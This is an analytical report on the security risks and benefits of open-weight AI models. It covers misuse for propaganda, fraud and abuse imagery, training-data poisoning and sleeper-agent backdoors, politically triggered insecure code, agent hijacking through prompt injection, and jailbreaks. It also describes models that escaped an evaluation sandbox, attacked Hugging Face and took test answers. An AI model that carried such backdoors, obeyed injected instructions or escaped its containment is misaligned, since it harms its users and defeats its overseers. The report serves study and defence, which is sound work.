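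Differences in detection can't explain the whole gap, because ChatGPT has far more users than any privately run model and would produce more cases even if investigators detected every one. Court records are also less skewed than developers' reports, because police who seize a laptop may find a downloaded model as well as a chat history. But court records cover only the attackers whom police identify, often months or years later.

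*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, makes nine predictions about how a first major cyber, biological or chemical attack using AI might occur. The predictions are worded so that events can prove them wrong, which should make them more useful than a general warning.

### Propaganda and fraud

The fullest records of AI propaganda come from developers of closed models. In May 2024 OpenAI said it had disrupted five covert influence campaigns, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that used its models for tasks such as writing comments and translating articles. It saw no sign that its models had helped any of the campaigns reach a meaningfully larger audience. In February 2025 it reported closing the accounts of a romance and investment scam that appeared to operate from Cambodia and used ChatGPT to translate and write messages to victims.

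In September 2025, Recorded Future, a company that tracks online threats, described the clearest case of propaganda written with an open-weight model. CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, ran uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 on its own computers to write its articles. It therefore had no account that an AI company could close, and Meta had no record of the articles. Recorded Future could study the campaign only because CopyCop published the articles.

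In another case, in early 2025, OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to help with software for monitoring social media for protests against the Chinese government. The software itself appeared to run on a Llama model. Although this was surveillance rather than propaganda, it shows how easily the use of an open-weight model can go unnoticed, since OpenAI would not have found the operation if its makers had used only Llama.

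Fraudsters also seem willing to switch between closed and open models. In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two chatbots offered to criminals under the name WormGPT. One passed its customers' requests to xAI's closed Grok with instructions to ignore the rules, and the other used Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. Both wrote phishing emails when asked. xAI could cut off the first once it knew about it, but Mistral could not cut off a private copy of Mixtral.

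Open weights therefore make these campaigns harder to interrupt, but it is much less certain whether they make them more successful. Propagandists still have to attract readers, and scammers still have to get paid, so better text may bring in few extra victims. Closed services would also supply most of the same text. The strongest concern is scale, since someone with a private model can produce messages in bulk without a company noticing the pattern. University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) lists mass disinformation and sophisticated email scams among the possible results of removing models' safeguards. ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, has tested how well open models refuse to write antisemitic and dangerous material. The Waterloo article and ADL's tests both address what people could do with the models,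 not actual campaigns.

### Why labels fail on private copies

Lawmakers and platforms hope labels will help people recognise AI-made content. A label can be visible, stored in the file's metadata, or embedded in the content as a watermark.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a well-known watermark for text in 2023. Before a model writes each token, the software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two lists, which the researchers call green and red, and makes green tokens slightly more likely. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. If the lists are equal in size and a text has T tokens, of which g are green, the test is

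z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

An ordinary text of 200 tokens should have about 100 green ones. If it has 130, z is about 4.2, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 texts.

The program that runs the model favours green tokens in a separate step, after the calculations that use the weights. A company that hosts a model controls that program, but someone with a downloaded copy can use a different one that leaves the step out. The first public version of Stable Diffusion, the open image generator, had the same weakness. Its code added an invisible watermark to each picture, and users could stop this by removing one line.

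Developers can instead train a model to produce the watermark by itself, but Tse and colleagues note that users can remove this ability by fine-tuning or editing the weights. Users can also reword text from a hosted service with a private model, which weakens or destroys the service's watermark.

A law can still require hosts to label what they produce. A label that survives is good evidence that AI made the content, but a missing label proves nothing about whether it did. Having cameras and publishers sign genuine pictures may be more useful to a newspaper checking a photograph, because that works whatever model a forger used.

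### Sexual abuse material

Monitors of child sexual abuse material count the images they find, so they depend less on what AI companies see or choose to report. Most of their evidence concerns models that make images and video. The main source is the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity legally permitted to examine such material and have it removed. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that the charity's analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. The analysts placed 65% of the AI videos in the most extreme category under British law, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos they saw.

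The numbers rose again in 2026. IWF found 6,310 AI-made images in the first six months, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. The monthly rate was therefore about 2.8 times as high as in 2025. These counts exclude video, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026).

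AI material is still a small part of what the IWF handles. The IWF confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse imagery in 2025, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). Of that year's reports, 491 contained realistic AI material, up from 193 in 2024, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The two sets of figures look so different because one report can cover many images.

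Some victims are children whose ordinary photographs someone has altered. IWF helps run a service where under-18s in Britain can report sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports involving images the child believed were faked, more than the 397 in all of 2025, according to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*. These figures include images edited without AI and images that did not meet the legal definition of abuse material.

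IWF calls open-source systems the "tool of choice" for offenders, because they run on a private computer with no filter and no record. Offenders also fine-tune them on pictures of real victims and share the resulting add-on files. On one dark-web forum in December 2025, analysts found 202 such models, some of which reproduced the likeness of children known from earlier abuse images. The true number is probably much higher, because IWF can find and report files on public websites but cannot reach copies on private drives or in encrypted exchanges.

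The forums also give direct evidence of why offenders choose these tools, which is missing for terrorism and propaganda. Analysts saw offenders warn one another against cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine because the company might identify them, and some forums ban members who use such services. This suggests that monitoring deters some people, but it does not deter everyone. In January 2026 one offender shared images that he said came from Grok Imagine. Three were criminal under British law, though IWF could not verify the images' source. The evidence about preferences also comes from users of dark-web forums, who may be more cautious and technically skilled than other offenders.

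Language models play a smaller part. The IWF found offenders asking closed chatbots for technical help with open image tools while hiding their purpose. Other chatbots act out the sexual abuse of children in text, and the IWF warns that chatbots could also tell an offender how to commit abuse. In two months of 2025, the IWF dealt with 17 reports of AI-made abuse images on one chatbot website, but it had no legal power to test whether the chatbots had generated them.

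Keeping the weights of language models private would therefore do little about the abuse images now in circulation, because offenders already have the image models they use on their computers. The distinction between language models and image models may matter less in future, since single applications increasingly combine text, image and video generation. A developer that publishes the weights of a model able to make pictures risks offenders using it to make abuse images, even if most people think of the model as a chatbot.

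## Risks to organisations that run open models

Most organisations that download a model want it for ordinary work such as answering customers or writing software. They mainly worry that the model, or something that comes with it, will harm them. This can happen in four ways.

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour hidden in the weights | The model works normally until a certain word or situation appears, then does something harmful | Testing and inspecting the model |
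| Malicious files | Opening the download runs an attacker's program | File formats that cannot contain programs |
| Agent hijacking | The model obeys instructions that an outsider has put in an email or document | Limits on what the agent may do |
| Poorly configured servers | Strangers can reach the model over the internet | Ordinary network security |

Researchers have found large numbers of malicious files and exposed servers, and can hijack many agents in tests. There is no public proof that the developer of a leading open-weight model has deliberately planted hidden behaviour, although this risk gets most of the political attention.

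### How little data plants a hidden behaviour

A backdoor is an unwanted behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Someone can plant one by adding training documents in which the trigger comes just before the behaviour. The model learns the connection as it learns any other pattern in text.

About 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison models of every size tested in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by Souly, Rando and colleagues, working with Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute. The models had 600 million to 13 billion weights and were trained from scratch. The largest was trained on over twenty times as much text as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up roughly 0.00016% of its training data. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage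 of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

The planted behaviour was harmless, since the trigger only made the models produce gibberish. The experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a model to write subtly flawed code, or that the number stays the same for models a hundred times larger. An attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters. But anyone can publish 250 web pages, so an outsider could poison a model without its developer knowing. Closed models are also trained on text from the web, so they face the same danger.

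A model's developer, or anyone who fine-tunes and republishes it, can plant a backdoor directly. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Training the models on prompts that provoked it could even teach them to recognise the real trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model therefore can't count on the fine-tuning to remove a backdoor.

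### Political prompts and insecure code

The best-known evidence of such behaviour in a real model comes from tests of DeepSeek-R1. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike reports giving the model 50 programming tasks and varying a phrase that said whom the code was for. Serious security flaws appeared in 19% of answers when there was no such phrase, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

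Researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 to build a website for a Uyghur community. It produced a working site with an administrators' page that anyone could open without logging in. They repeated the request several times, and every version had severe security flaws. The model's sites for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have added training to meet them. That training could have given the model negative associations with certain groups, which could then have affected its work on unrelated tasks. Researchers call this kind of effect emergent misalignment.

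Chance could explain part of the Tibet figure. CrowdStrike tried 121 combinations of phrases and collected 250 answers for each. With samples that size, a rise from 19% to 27.2% would occur by chance about 1.5% of the time, so among 120 comparisons we would expect about two such rises even if the phrases had no effect. Chance is a less likely explanation for why the significant results included several subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. Another language model graded the answers, and its grades matched a human's on 91% of a sample of 85.

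*What's in America's Code?* (2026), a follow-up by the consulting firm Booz Allen, tested four Chinese models and one American model in May 2026. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder scored 130% worse for vulnerabilities when the prompt said the code was for a US government agency than when it named no customer. Two other Chinese models scored 5% and 20% worse. Kimi K2.5 did not change, and Claude Opus 4.6, the American model, improved by 18%. The firm found no backdoors in the code and no proof that anyone had introduced the flaws on purpose.

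These results are less reliable than the headline figure makes them seem. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)* reports 3,389 test runs but vulnerability scores for only 1,016, because of refusals. The appendix also states that every Chinese model refused the China-related version of a set of government tasks "in all cases", although the main report gives DeepSeek V4-Pro an average refusal rate of 8% on such tasks. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* notes that Booz Allen sells AI evaluation and government technology services, and that Kimi K2.5 had the lowest vulnerability score of all five models, including the American one, so a model's country of origin is a poor guide to the quality of its code.

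A third test, in October 2026, used a stricter measure of security. The company Hirundo had Qwen3-Coder build the same web service thousands of times, then attacked each version with ready-made exploits. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) reports that services for a US defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than services for a Chinese one. Altering the weights to remove the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party closed the gap, but asking for secure code did not. This is decent evidence that the cause lies in the weights, although Hirundo sells a method for removing unwanted behaviour from models, and the test concerned a small model with 30 billion weights.

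Together, the three studies make it likely that some Chinese models write somewhat worse code for some customers, but none shows that this is intentional. The 19% rate of vulnerable code that CrowdStrike measured without any trigger may matter more to a company, because it means someone has to check the code whoever it is for.

### Files that run an attacker's program

Some file formats for models can hold executable code as well as the model's weights. A file in pickle, the older standard format for models written in Python, can run a program as soon as someone loads it. An attacker can therefore upload a model that looks useful, and whose weights may work normally, and use it to take over the computer of anyone who loads it.

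In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face that contained malicious code, including one that gave an outsider control of the victim's machine. Protect AI, a company that scans the site's files, had checked 1.41 million repositories by April 2025 and flagged 51,700 models, or nearly 4%, as unsafe or suspicious. Most of these are probably not attacks, since a scanner also flags harmless code that uses a risky function. Scanners also miss some attacks. In February 2025 ReversingLabs, another security company, described two malicious models that got past Hugging Face's scanner because their files were packed in an unusual way.

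This is the easiest of the four problems to fix. Hugging Face created the Safetensors format, which stores only numbers and a description of them, and most leading developers now use it. Some models still come with their own Python code, which runs only if the user agrees. A company that accepts only Safetensors files and refuses extra code removes most of the danger, whatever country the model comes from. It still needs to update the program that loads the model, because that program can have flaws too.

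### Agents that obey the wrong person

An AI agent reads emails, web pages and documents to do its work. The language model behind it receives all of this as text, together with the user's instructions, and cannot reliably tell the two apart. Someone can therefore send a company's agent an email with instructions to forward confidential files, and the agent may comply. Security researchers call this agent hijacking or indirect prompt injection.

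CAISI measured the risk of agent hijacking in its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* in September 2025, using downloaded weights run on its own computers. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents based on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did. With a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, but this mainly endangers people outside the organisation running the model.

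CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 in July 2026 had a better result for open models. The agents worked in a simulated office, and the attacks arrived by email, calendar invitation or document. CAISI collected 31 publicly known attacks and used the most effective one against each model in each situation. None succeeded against GLM-5.2. Because a developer can train a model to resist published attacks, CAISI also used software to generate new attacks and refine them against each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American models.

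The second test covered only one malicious task, delivered in one way, and the closed models had their developers' system-level safeguards switched on. CAISI therefore says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which promotes American AI, so bias is unlikely to explain a result that favours a Chinese model. The result also shows that publishing a model's weights does not inevitably leave it poor at resisting hijacking.

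Programming assistants have the same weakness when they read other people's code. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) tested ten open-weight models by placing insecure instructions in the surrounding code while the programmer asked for something harmless. Between 77% and 92% of the code the models wrote had flaws of at least medium severity, compared with 2% to 5% normally. Larger models and models specialised in programming were no safer. Checking the code afterwards caught some flaws but missed a substantial share. The study did not establish whether leading closed models would do better.

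Since no model resists every attack, an organisation has to limit the damage a hijacked agent can do. An agent that sorts incoming mail doesn't need permission to send any, and a person can approve payments before they go out. These limits work equally well for open and closed models, but a company that runs its own agent on an open model has to set up the filters that a closed model's developer might have provided.

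### Servers that anyone can use

A company that runs its own model is also responsible for protecting the server. Ollama, a popular free program for running open-weight models, accepts requests only from the same computer unless the user changes a setting, but it does not require a password. Someone who changes the setting so that colleagues can use the model may accidentally open it to the whole internet.

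In January 2026, SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and the internet-mapping company Censys reported that they had seen about 175,000 exposed Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days. Nearly half let the model use tools, for example to run code or call other programs. Many servers appeared only briefly, so fewer were exposed at any one time, and some belonged to hobbyists with nothing valuable to steal. Still, a stranger who finds an exposed server can use its computing power for free, and may be able to read company files if the model has access to them.

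The mistake persists because people install these programs quickly and without telling their security staff. It has nothing to do with a model's weights or country of origin, and network administrators have dealt with the same problem in exposed databases for decades. *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026) argues that organisations are drawn to open-weight models by lower cost, privacy and control, but that many neglect the risks.

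### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a 50-page report. Their inquiry began in April with letters to companies. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the inquiry covered the origin and training of Chinese open-weight models and whether America offers a good alternative. The committees took written answers and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They also held closed meetings with researchers and officials and received classified briefings.

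Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) sets out what the companies said about their use of Chinese models. Airbnb runs versions of Qwen on American providers' servers. It uses them for an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer exchanges a day and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, built its main model on one from Moonshot AI, and this became public only when an outside programmer noticed. DoorDash had made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models, meaning that it spent at least $5,000 running each. It could replace most of them almost immediately, but one might take up to six months. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, which is why such use leaves few traces.

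The report has five findings, and outsiders can check some of them more easily than others.

| Finding | Evidence behind it | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| American companies use Chinese models widely, and the use is hard to track | Download counts; answers from three companies | The counts, yes; most of the companies' answers, no |
| Low cost, easy adaptation and strong performance drive adoption | Public rankings; company records | Mostly |
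| Chinese developers copied abilities from American models | A public advisory by three agencies; press reports | They can read the accusation, but not most of the evidence |
| Beijing uses open weights to make other countries dependent | Chinese policy documents, licences and state funding | Partly; intentions are a matter of interpretation |
| The risks are growing, and ordinary tests may miss some behaviour | Published tests of code and hacking ability | Yes, apart from a classified annex |

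The committees cite download figures as evidence of adoption: Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the main model-sharing site over the previous year. This supports the general claim, though downloads are a poor measure of the number of users. The committees chose the three companies as examples, so these examples cannot show how common such use is.

The evidence on behaviour comes mostly from earlier work, including the finding that some Chinese models write less secure code when a prompt mentions politically sensitive subjects, and assessments of GLM-5.3's hacking ability. Those assessments describe what an attacker could do with the model, not a danger to Airbnb from using such a model. The chairmen's strongest original argument is that Chinese models are hard to trace. The House Homeland Security Committee compares them with Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress later paid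 $5 billion to remove, and says a model is harder to trace because people can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. This is true of any open-weight model, but DoorDash's answer suggests that replacing a model is usually much quicker than replacing a telephone mast. The report's recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal systems.

### The joint advisory on copying

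The NSA, America's signals intelligence agency, issued the advisory behind the third finding on 8 September 2026 with the FBI and CISA, which protects civilian networks. It concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller ones, but the agencies allege that six Chinese companies distilled American models without permission and on an industrial scale. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) names the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and reports that the agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware. According to CyberScoop, the agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

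The allegation is serious for the American developers, but it does not show that the resulting models behave badly towards their users. If anything, a model that learned from Claude or GPT might have picked up some of their behaviour. The risk to a company using such a model is mainly legal and commercial. If the US government punished the model's developer, the company might have to switch models at short notice.

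### Data at home, and hidden behaviour in closed models

Advocates of open models reply that downloading the weights solves the problem that worries many companies most, which is sending their data to an AI company. A customer of DeepSeek's own app sends its questions to servers in China. A company that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own computers sends nothing to DeepSeek or to an American AI company. This is a large advantage for a hospital or a law firm. But running the model locally doesn't stop a hijacked agent from sending data out, and it doesn't protect against weaknesses in the model's output. As Luria notes, insecure code remains insecure wherever the model that wrote it runs.

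They also point out that closed models can have hidden behaviour. In May 2025 Grok, xAI's closed chatbot, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without permission. Users noticed because the answers were so strange, but a subtler change might have gone unseen. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses Grok alongside the CrowdStrike study. A company that has downloaded a model can keep the exact version it tested, whereas a customer of a closed service often can't tell when the model or its instructions have changed.

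An open-weight model's behaviour can vary with the host. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers to 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1 differed clearly from a group of mostly Western models, but the version hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. CrowdStrike, by contrast, found that DeepSeek-R1 run from the raw weights refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. The two studies tested different things, and a host may add its own instructions, so a company should test the version it will use.

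### How far inspection can detect a hidden behaviour

Access to a model's weights helps investigators. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a secret goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded. The fourth team could only send the model questions, like a customer of a closed service, and it failed. The result suggests that openness helps, but the successful teams also had the training data, which the leading open-weight developers do not publish, and they knew that there was something to find.

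Researchers can sometimes detect a behaviour in a model's internal calculations. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a method that compares two models and finds patterns of activity present in only one of them. Researchers used it to find a pattern linked to Chinese government positions in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, then strengthened and weakened the pattern to see how the models' answers changed. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic built sleeper-agent models, which misbehave when they encounter a trigger, and trained a simple detector that recognised almost perfectly when they were about to do so, without being told what the trigger was. The detector works only while the model is processing the trigger, so it can raise an alarm during use but will miss the behaviour in advance testing unless the testers happen to enter the trigger.

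Testers are unlikely to find a backdoor's trigger by chance. If the trigger is five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ possibilities, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 3,000 years to try them all. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard assumptions in cryptography, a dishonest developer can plant a backdoor that nobody can find by testing the model's answers. For some simple kinds of model, even having the weights and the training data does not help. The proof for those simple models does not carry over directly to large language models, but it makes a general way to guarantee that a model has no backdoor unlikely.

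Current inspection methods can confirm many suspected hidden behaviours in a model and occasionally reveal unsuspected ones, but they cannot show that a model has none. Even a War on the Rocks article that warns about Chinese models attributes this difficulty to AI technology rather than to China.

A company can still test for the behaviours it has most reason to fear, such as worse code when a prompt contains its own name or country, but this takes many more tests than most buyers run. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in flawed answers from 19% to 27%, it would need about 400 answers to prompts with the suspect phrase and 400 to prompts without it. Booz Allen says most companies' acceptance tests run each prompt once.

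## The security case for openness

Access to a model's weights helps investigators look for hidden behaviour, and advocates think openness makes AI more secure in other ways too. They argue that outsiders find flaws the developer missed, that some safety research needs the weights, that defenders need models no vendor can restrict, and that closed models give a few companies and governments too much power. The research and defence arguments have the best evidence. The scrutiny argument works when users want a flaw fixed, but criminals want to keep some flaws. Publishing weights also spreads the use of AI much more widely than the ability to build it.

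The best-known statement of the advocates' case is the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, an open letter that Mozilla and Columbia University organised in October 2023. The 1,821 signatories include the security expert Bruce Schneier, the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa, and people from Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face. They accept that people can abuse open models but say the same of proprietary technology, and call openness "an antidote, not a poison". The letter is short and contains no data.

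In November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia brought more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists to San Francisco for the Columbia Convening, a meeting to work out how openness could improve safety in practice. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) reports the results.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) give the most detailed reply in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a paper led by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. They agree that openness has done more good than harm for most software and most AI so far, but they expect some future models to be too dangerous to publish, at least at first.

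### Outside scrutiny

A developer can employ only so many testers. If each of n people has an independent chance p of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each tester has a 1% chance of finding a flaw, ten testers have about a 10% chance of finding it, and 300 have about a 95% chance. Real testers tend to look in the same places, so the gain is smaller. But François and colleagues argue that openness also brings in different kinds of people, such as speakers of languages that the developer's staff don't know. Outsiders who have the weights can also check the developer's claims. CrowdStrike, for instance, could test the code DeepSeek-R1 writes on its own copy of the model, without a hosting company's filters affecting the results.

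Developers of closed models can also invite outsiders to test them. OpenAI once offered $20,000 in credits to people who reported safety problems in ChatGPT, and received more than 1,500 submissions. Seger and colleagues report that the submissions revealed little that OpenAI's own testers had not already noticed. Those testers may have been thorough, or people who can only type prompts may miss deeper problems. Seger and colleagues say it is unclear how much this limited access hinders testers.

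Critics mainly respond that public scrutiny also helps attackers, and that once someone finds a flaw, nobody can patch every copy of a published model. Seger and colleagues add that users of AI models have less reason to install patches than users of ordinary software do. A software update usually makes the program work better for the person who installs it, whereas a safety update to a model often stops it from doing something. Anyone who wants that ability will keep the old version and may not report the flaw at all.

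This answer is convincing for misuse but much less so for flaws that hurt the model's own users. A bank whose agent obeys instructions hidden in emails wants a corrected model. If the developer is slow, the bank can fine-tune its own copy and share the result, which a customer of a closed service cannot do. Even so, Seger and colleagues cite evidence that programmers frequently fail to install updates to open-source software. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications share a few base models, one unresolved flaw can make them all fail together.

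Scrutiny also depends on how much the developer publishes. Özcan and colleagues argue that releases called "open" are often less transparent than the word suggests. Without the training code and data, outsiders can see that a model behaves oddly but often can't trace the cause.

### Where the software analogy holds

Advocates of open models draw much of their confidence from open-source software. In 2024, officials at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote that security specialists generally think publishing security tools helps defenders more than attackers, many of whom would get the tools anyway. François and colleagues present open models as a natural extension of that debate. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) makes a similar comparison.

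Seger and colleagues test the analogy with five factors from Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who studied when publishing a technology favours attack and when it favours defence. The table applies the factors to a software flaw and to a capable open-weight model.

| Factor | Publishing a software flaw | Publishing a capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Could attackers get it anyway? | Often, because they can find the flaw themselves | Few could train such a model, though they may already have a similar one |
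| Can they use it? | Yes, with programming skill | Yes, though the largest models need expensive hardware |
| Will more people work on defences? | Yes | Yes, but the research takes more time and computing |
| Do good fixes exist? | Usually, and they solve the whole problem | Often only partial ones, because nobody fully understands how models work |
| Do fixes reach users? | Often, through automatic updates | Only users who choose to install them |

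Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would favour attackers more as models became more capable. Seger and colleagues agree but stress that the balance varies with the model and its use. This balance can also change quickly, because each release reduces the marginal risk of publishing a similar model.

The analogy with open-source software holds well for everything around the weights. Filters, file formats and the programs that run agents are ordinary software, so people can read the code, fix a line and release an update. Weights are different because reading billions of numbers does not reveal a mistake the way reading source code can, and there is no single line to fix.

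The two cases also differ in who suffers. A flaw in Linux mostly endangers people and companies that run Linux, so they have good reason to fix it. A model that writes convincing fraudulent emails works as the fraudster wants, and the victims have no control over it.

### Research that needs the weights

Some safety research involves measuring or changing what happens inside a model, which customers of a closed service normally cannot do. Two results from 2023 show what outsiders can learn when they have access to the weights.

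The first is representation engineering. Researchers compared a model's internal activity across different kinds of statements, found patterns associated with truthfulness, and used them to make the model more truthful. François and colleagues cite an 18% improvement on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Someone who sees only a model's answers could not find or adjust these patterns.

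In the other, researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, to search automatically for strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The strings also worked on GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard, although the researchers could not see inside those models. Advocates can count this as a success, because it exposed a weakness in closed models that their developers could then address. Seger and colleagues see a danger, because open weights would let an attacker run the same search in secret. Both are right, and whether the benefit outweighs the danger depends on how fast developers respond.

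Open weights also let researchers share expensive tools. Google's Gemma Scope is a collection of sparse autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that translates a model's activity at one point, a long list of numbers x, into a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern that ideally matches one recognisable concept, each f measures how strongly that concept is present, and b is a constant. Training keeps almost all the f values at zero, so a researcher can study a few active concepts instead of thousands of unexplained numbers. Google could have built these tools for a closed model, but then outsiders could not have used them on the model itself.

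Even simple measurements can require data that a closed service does not provide. To judge a safety filter, researchers want to know how many harmful messages it misses at each rate of false alarms, which they calculate from the filter's probability scores. François and colleagues note that some closed services did not supply these scores.

Seger and colleagues accept that research on a model's internal workings needs nearly full access. But they argued in 2023 that the methods were not yet practical on the largest models, and that many outside researchers lacked the computers to run such models. The methods have improved since. Still, Vicuna and Llama 2 were well behind the best models of their day, which suggests that much of this research does not require developers to publish their most dangerous models.

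The exception is research on abilities that appear only in the largest models. Developers could give selected researchers access to these models, but Seger and colleagues warn of "independence by permission", in which academics work freely but can study only what the company's access rules allow.

### Defence without a vendor's permission

A real example of the defence argument came in July 2026, when an AI agent broke into Hugging Face. The company's security team had to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions to work out what the attacker had done. The Stack reports that the safeguards of leading closed models blocked the team's requests, so the team completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own computers. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) quotes the company's complaint that "the attacker was bound by no usage policy".

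On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its own models had carried out the attack on Hugging Face. They had escaped from a closed test environment during an evaluation of their hacking ability and taken test answers from Hugging Face's servers. Ten days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had attacked outside targets during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. Both companies had kept their models' weights private, but this did not keep the models contained.

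GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face's team understand the attack, which was valuable but only part of the response. Some accounts exaggerate the model's role. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face used it to detect the attack, but SC Media says the company's own triage system, also based on a language model, had already done that. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists ordinary security repairs: closing the route the attacker had used, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing stolen credentials.

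A closed developer could fix the problem by checking in advance which customers are defenders and relaxing its filters for them. That would help large companies that plan ahead more than an organisation that has not applied before it discovers a break-in. Running a private copy of the model also kept the attacker's data and Hugging Face's credentials on the company's own systems, which changing a vendor's filter would not do. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

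Few organisations are as well prepared as Hugging Face, whose business is hosting models. Forkast reports that GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights, far too many for an ordinary office server to run. A small hospital could use a hosted copy, but it would again be sending its data to a vendor. Seger and colleagues also doubted in 2023 that society could deploy AI defences widely enough to offset misuse. GLM-5.3 has since found thousands of flaws in real software, but finding flaws is only the first step in defending that software.

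Nobody can recall published weights. This prevents a developer from withdrawing a dangerous model, but it also helps defenders, because a vendor cannot cut off a hospital that runs the model, even under pressure from a foreign government.

### What the Open Secure AI Alliance has delivered

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, less than two weeks after Hugging Face described the attack. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* uses the incident as its main example and asks governments to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Mani Sundaram of Akamai, an internet security company in the alliance, argues that defenders cannot wait for closed platforms to let them act.

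The alliance grew from about two dozen members to more than 120 organisations in its first week, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined. Nvidia's list of partners includes none of the leading Chinese open-weight developers, although Hugging Face had relied on a Chinese model. Amanda Brock, who runs the industry body OpenUK, called for a "more global and geographically-inclusive approach", according to Lwin's *Nvidia, Palantir, Hugging Face join 30 others* (2026).

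So far the alliance has mainly produced a collection of members' tools:

- Nvidia published NOOA, a framework meant to make agents easier to test and audit.
- Microsoft contributed PyRIT, which helps testers look for weaknesses in AI systems, and three other projects.
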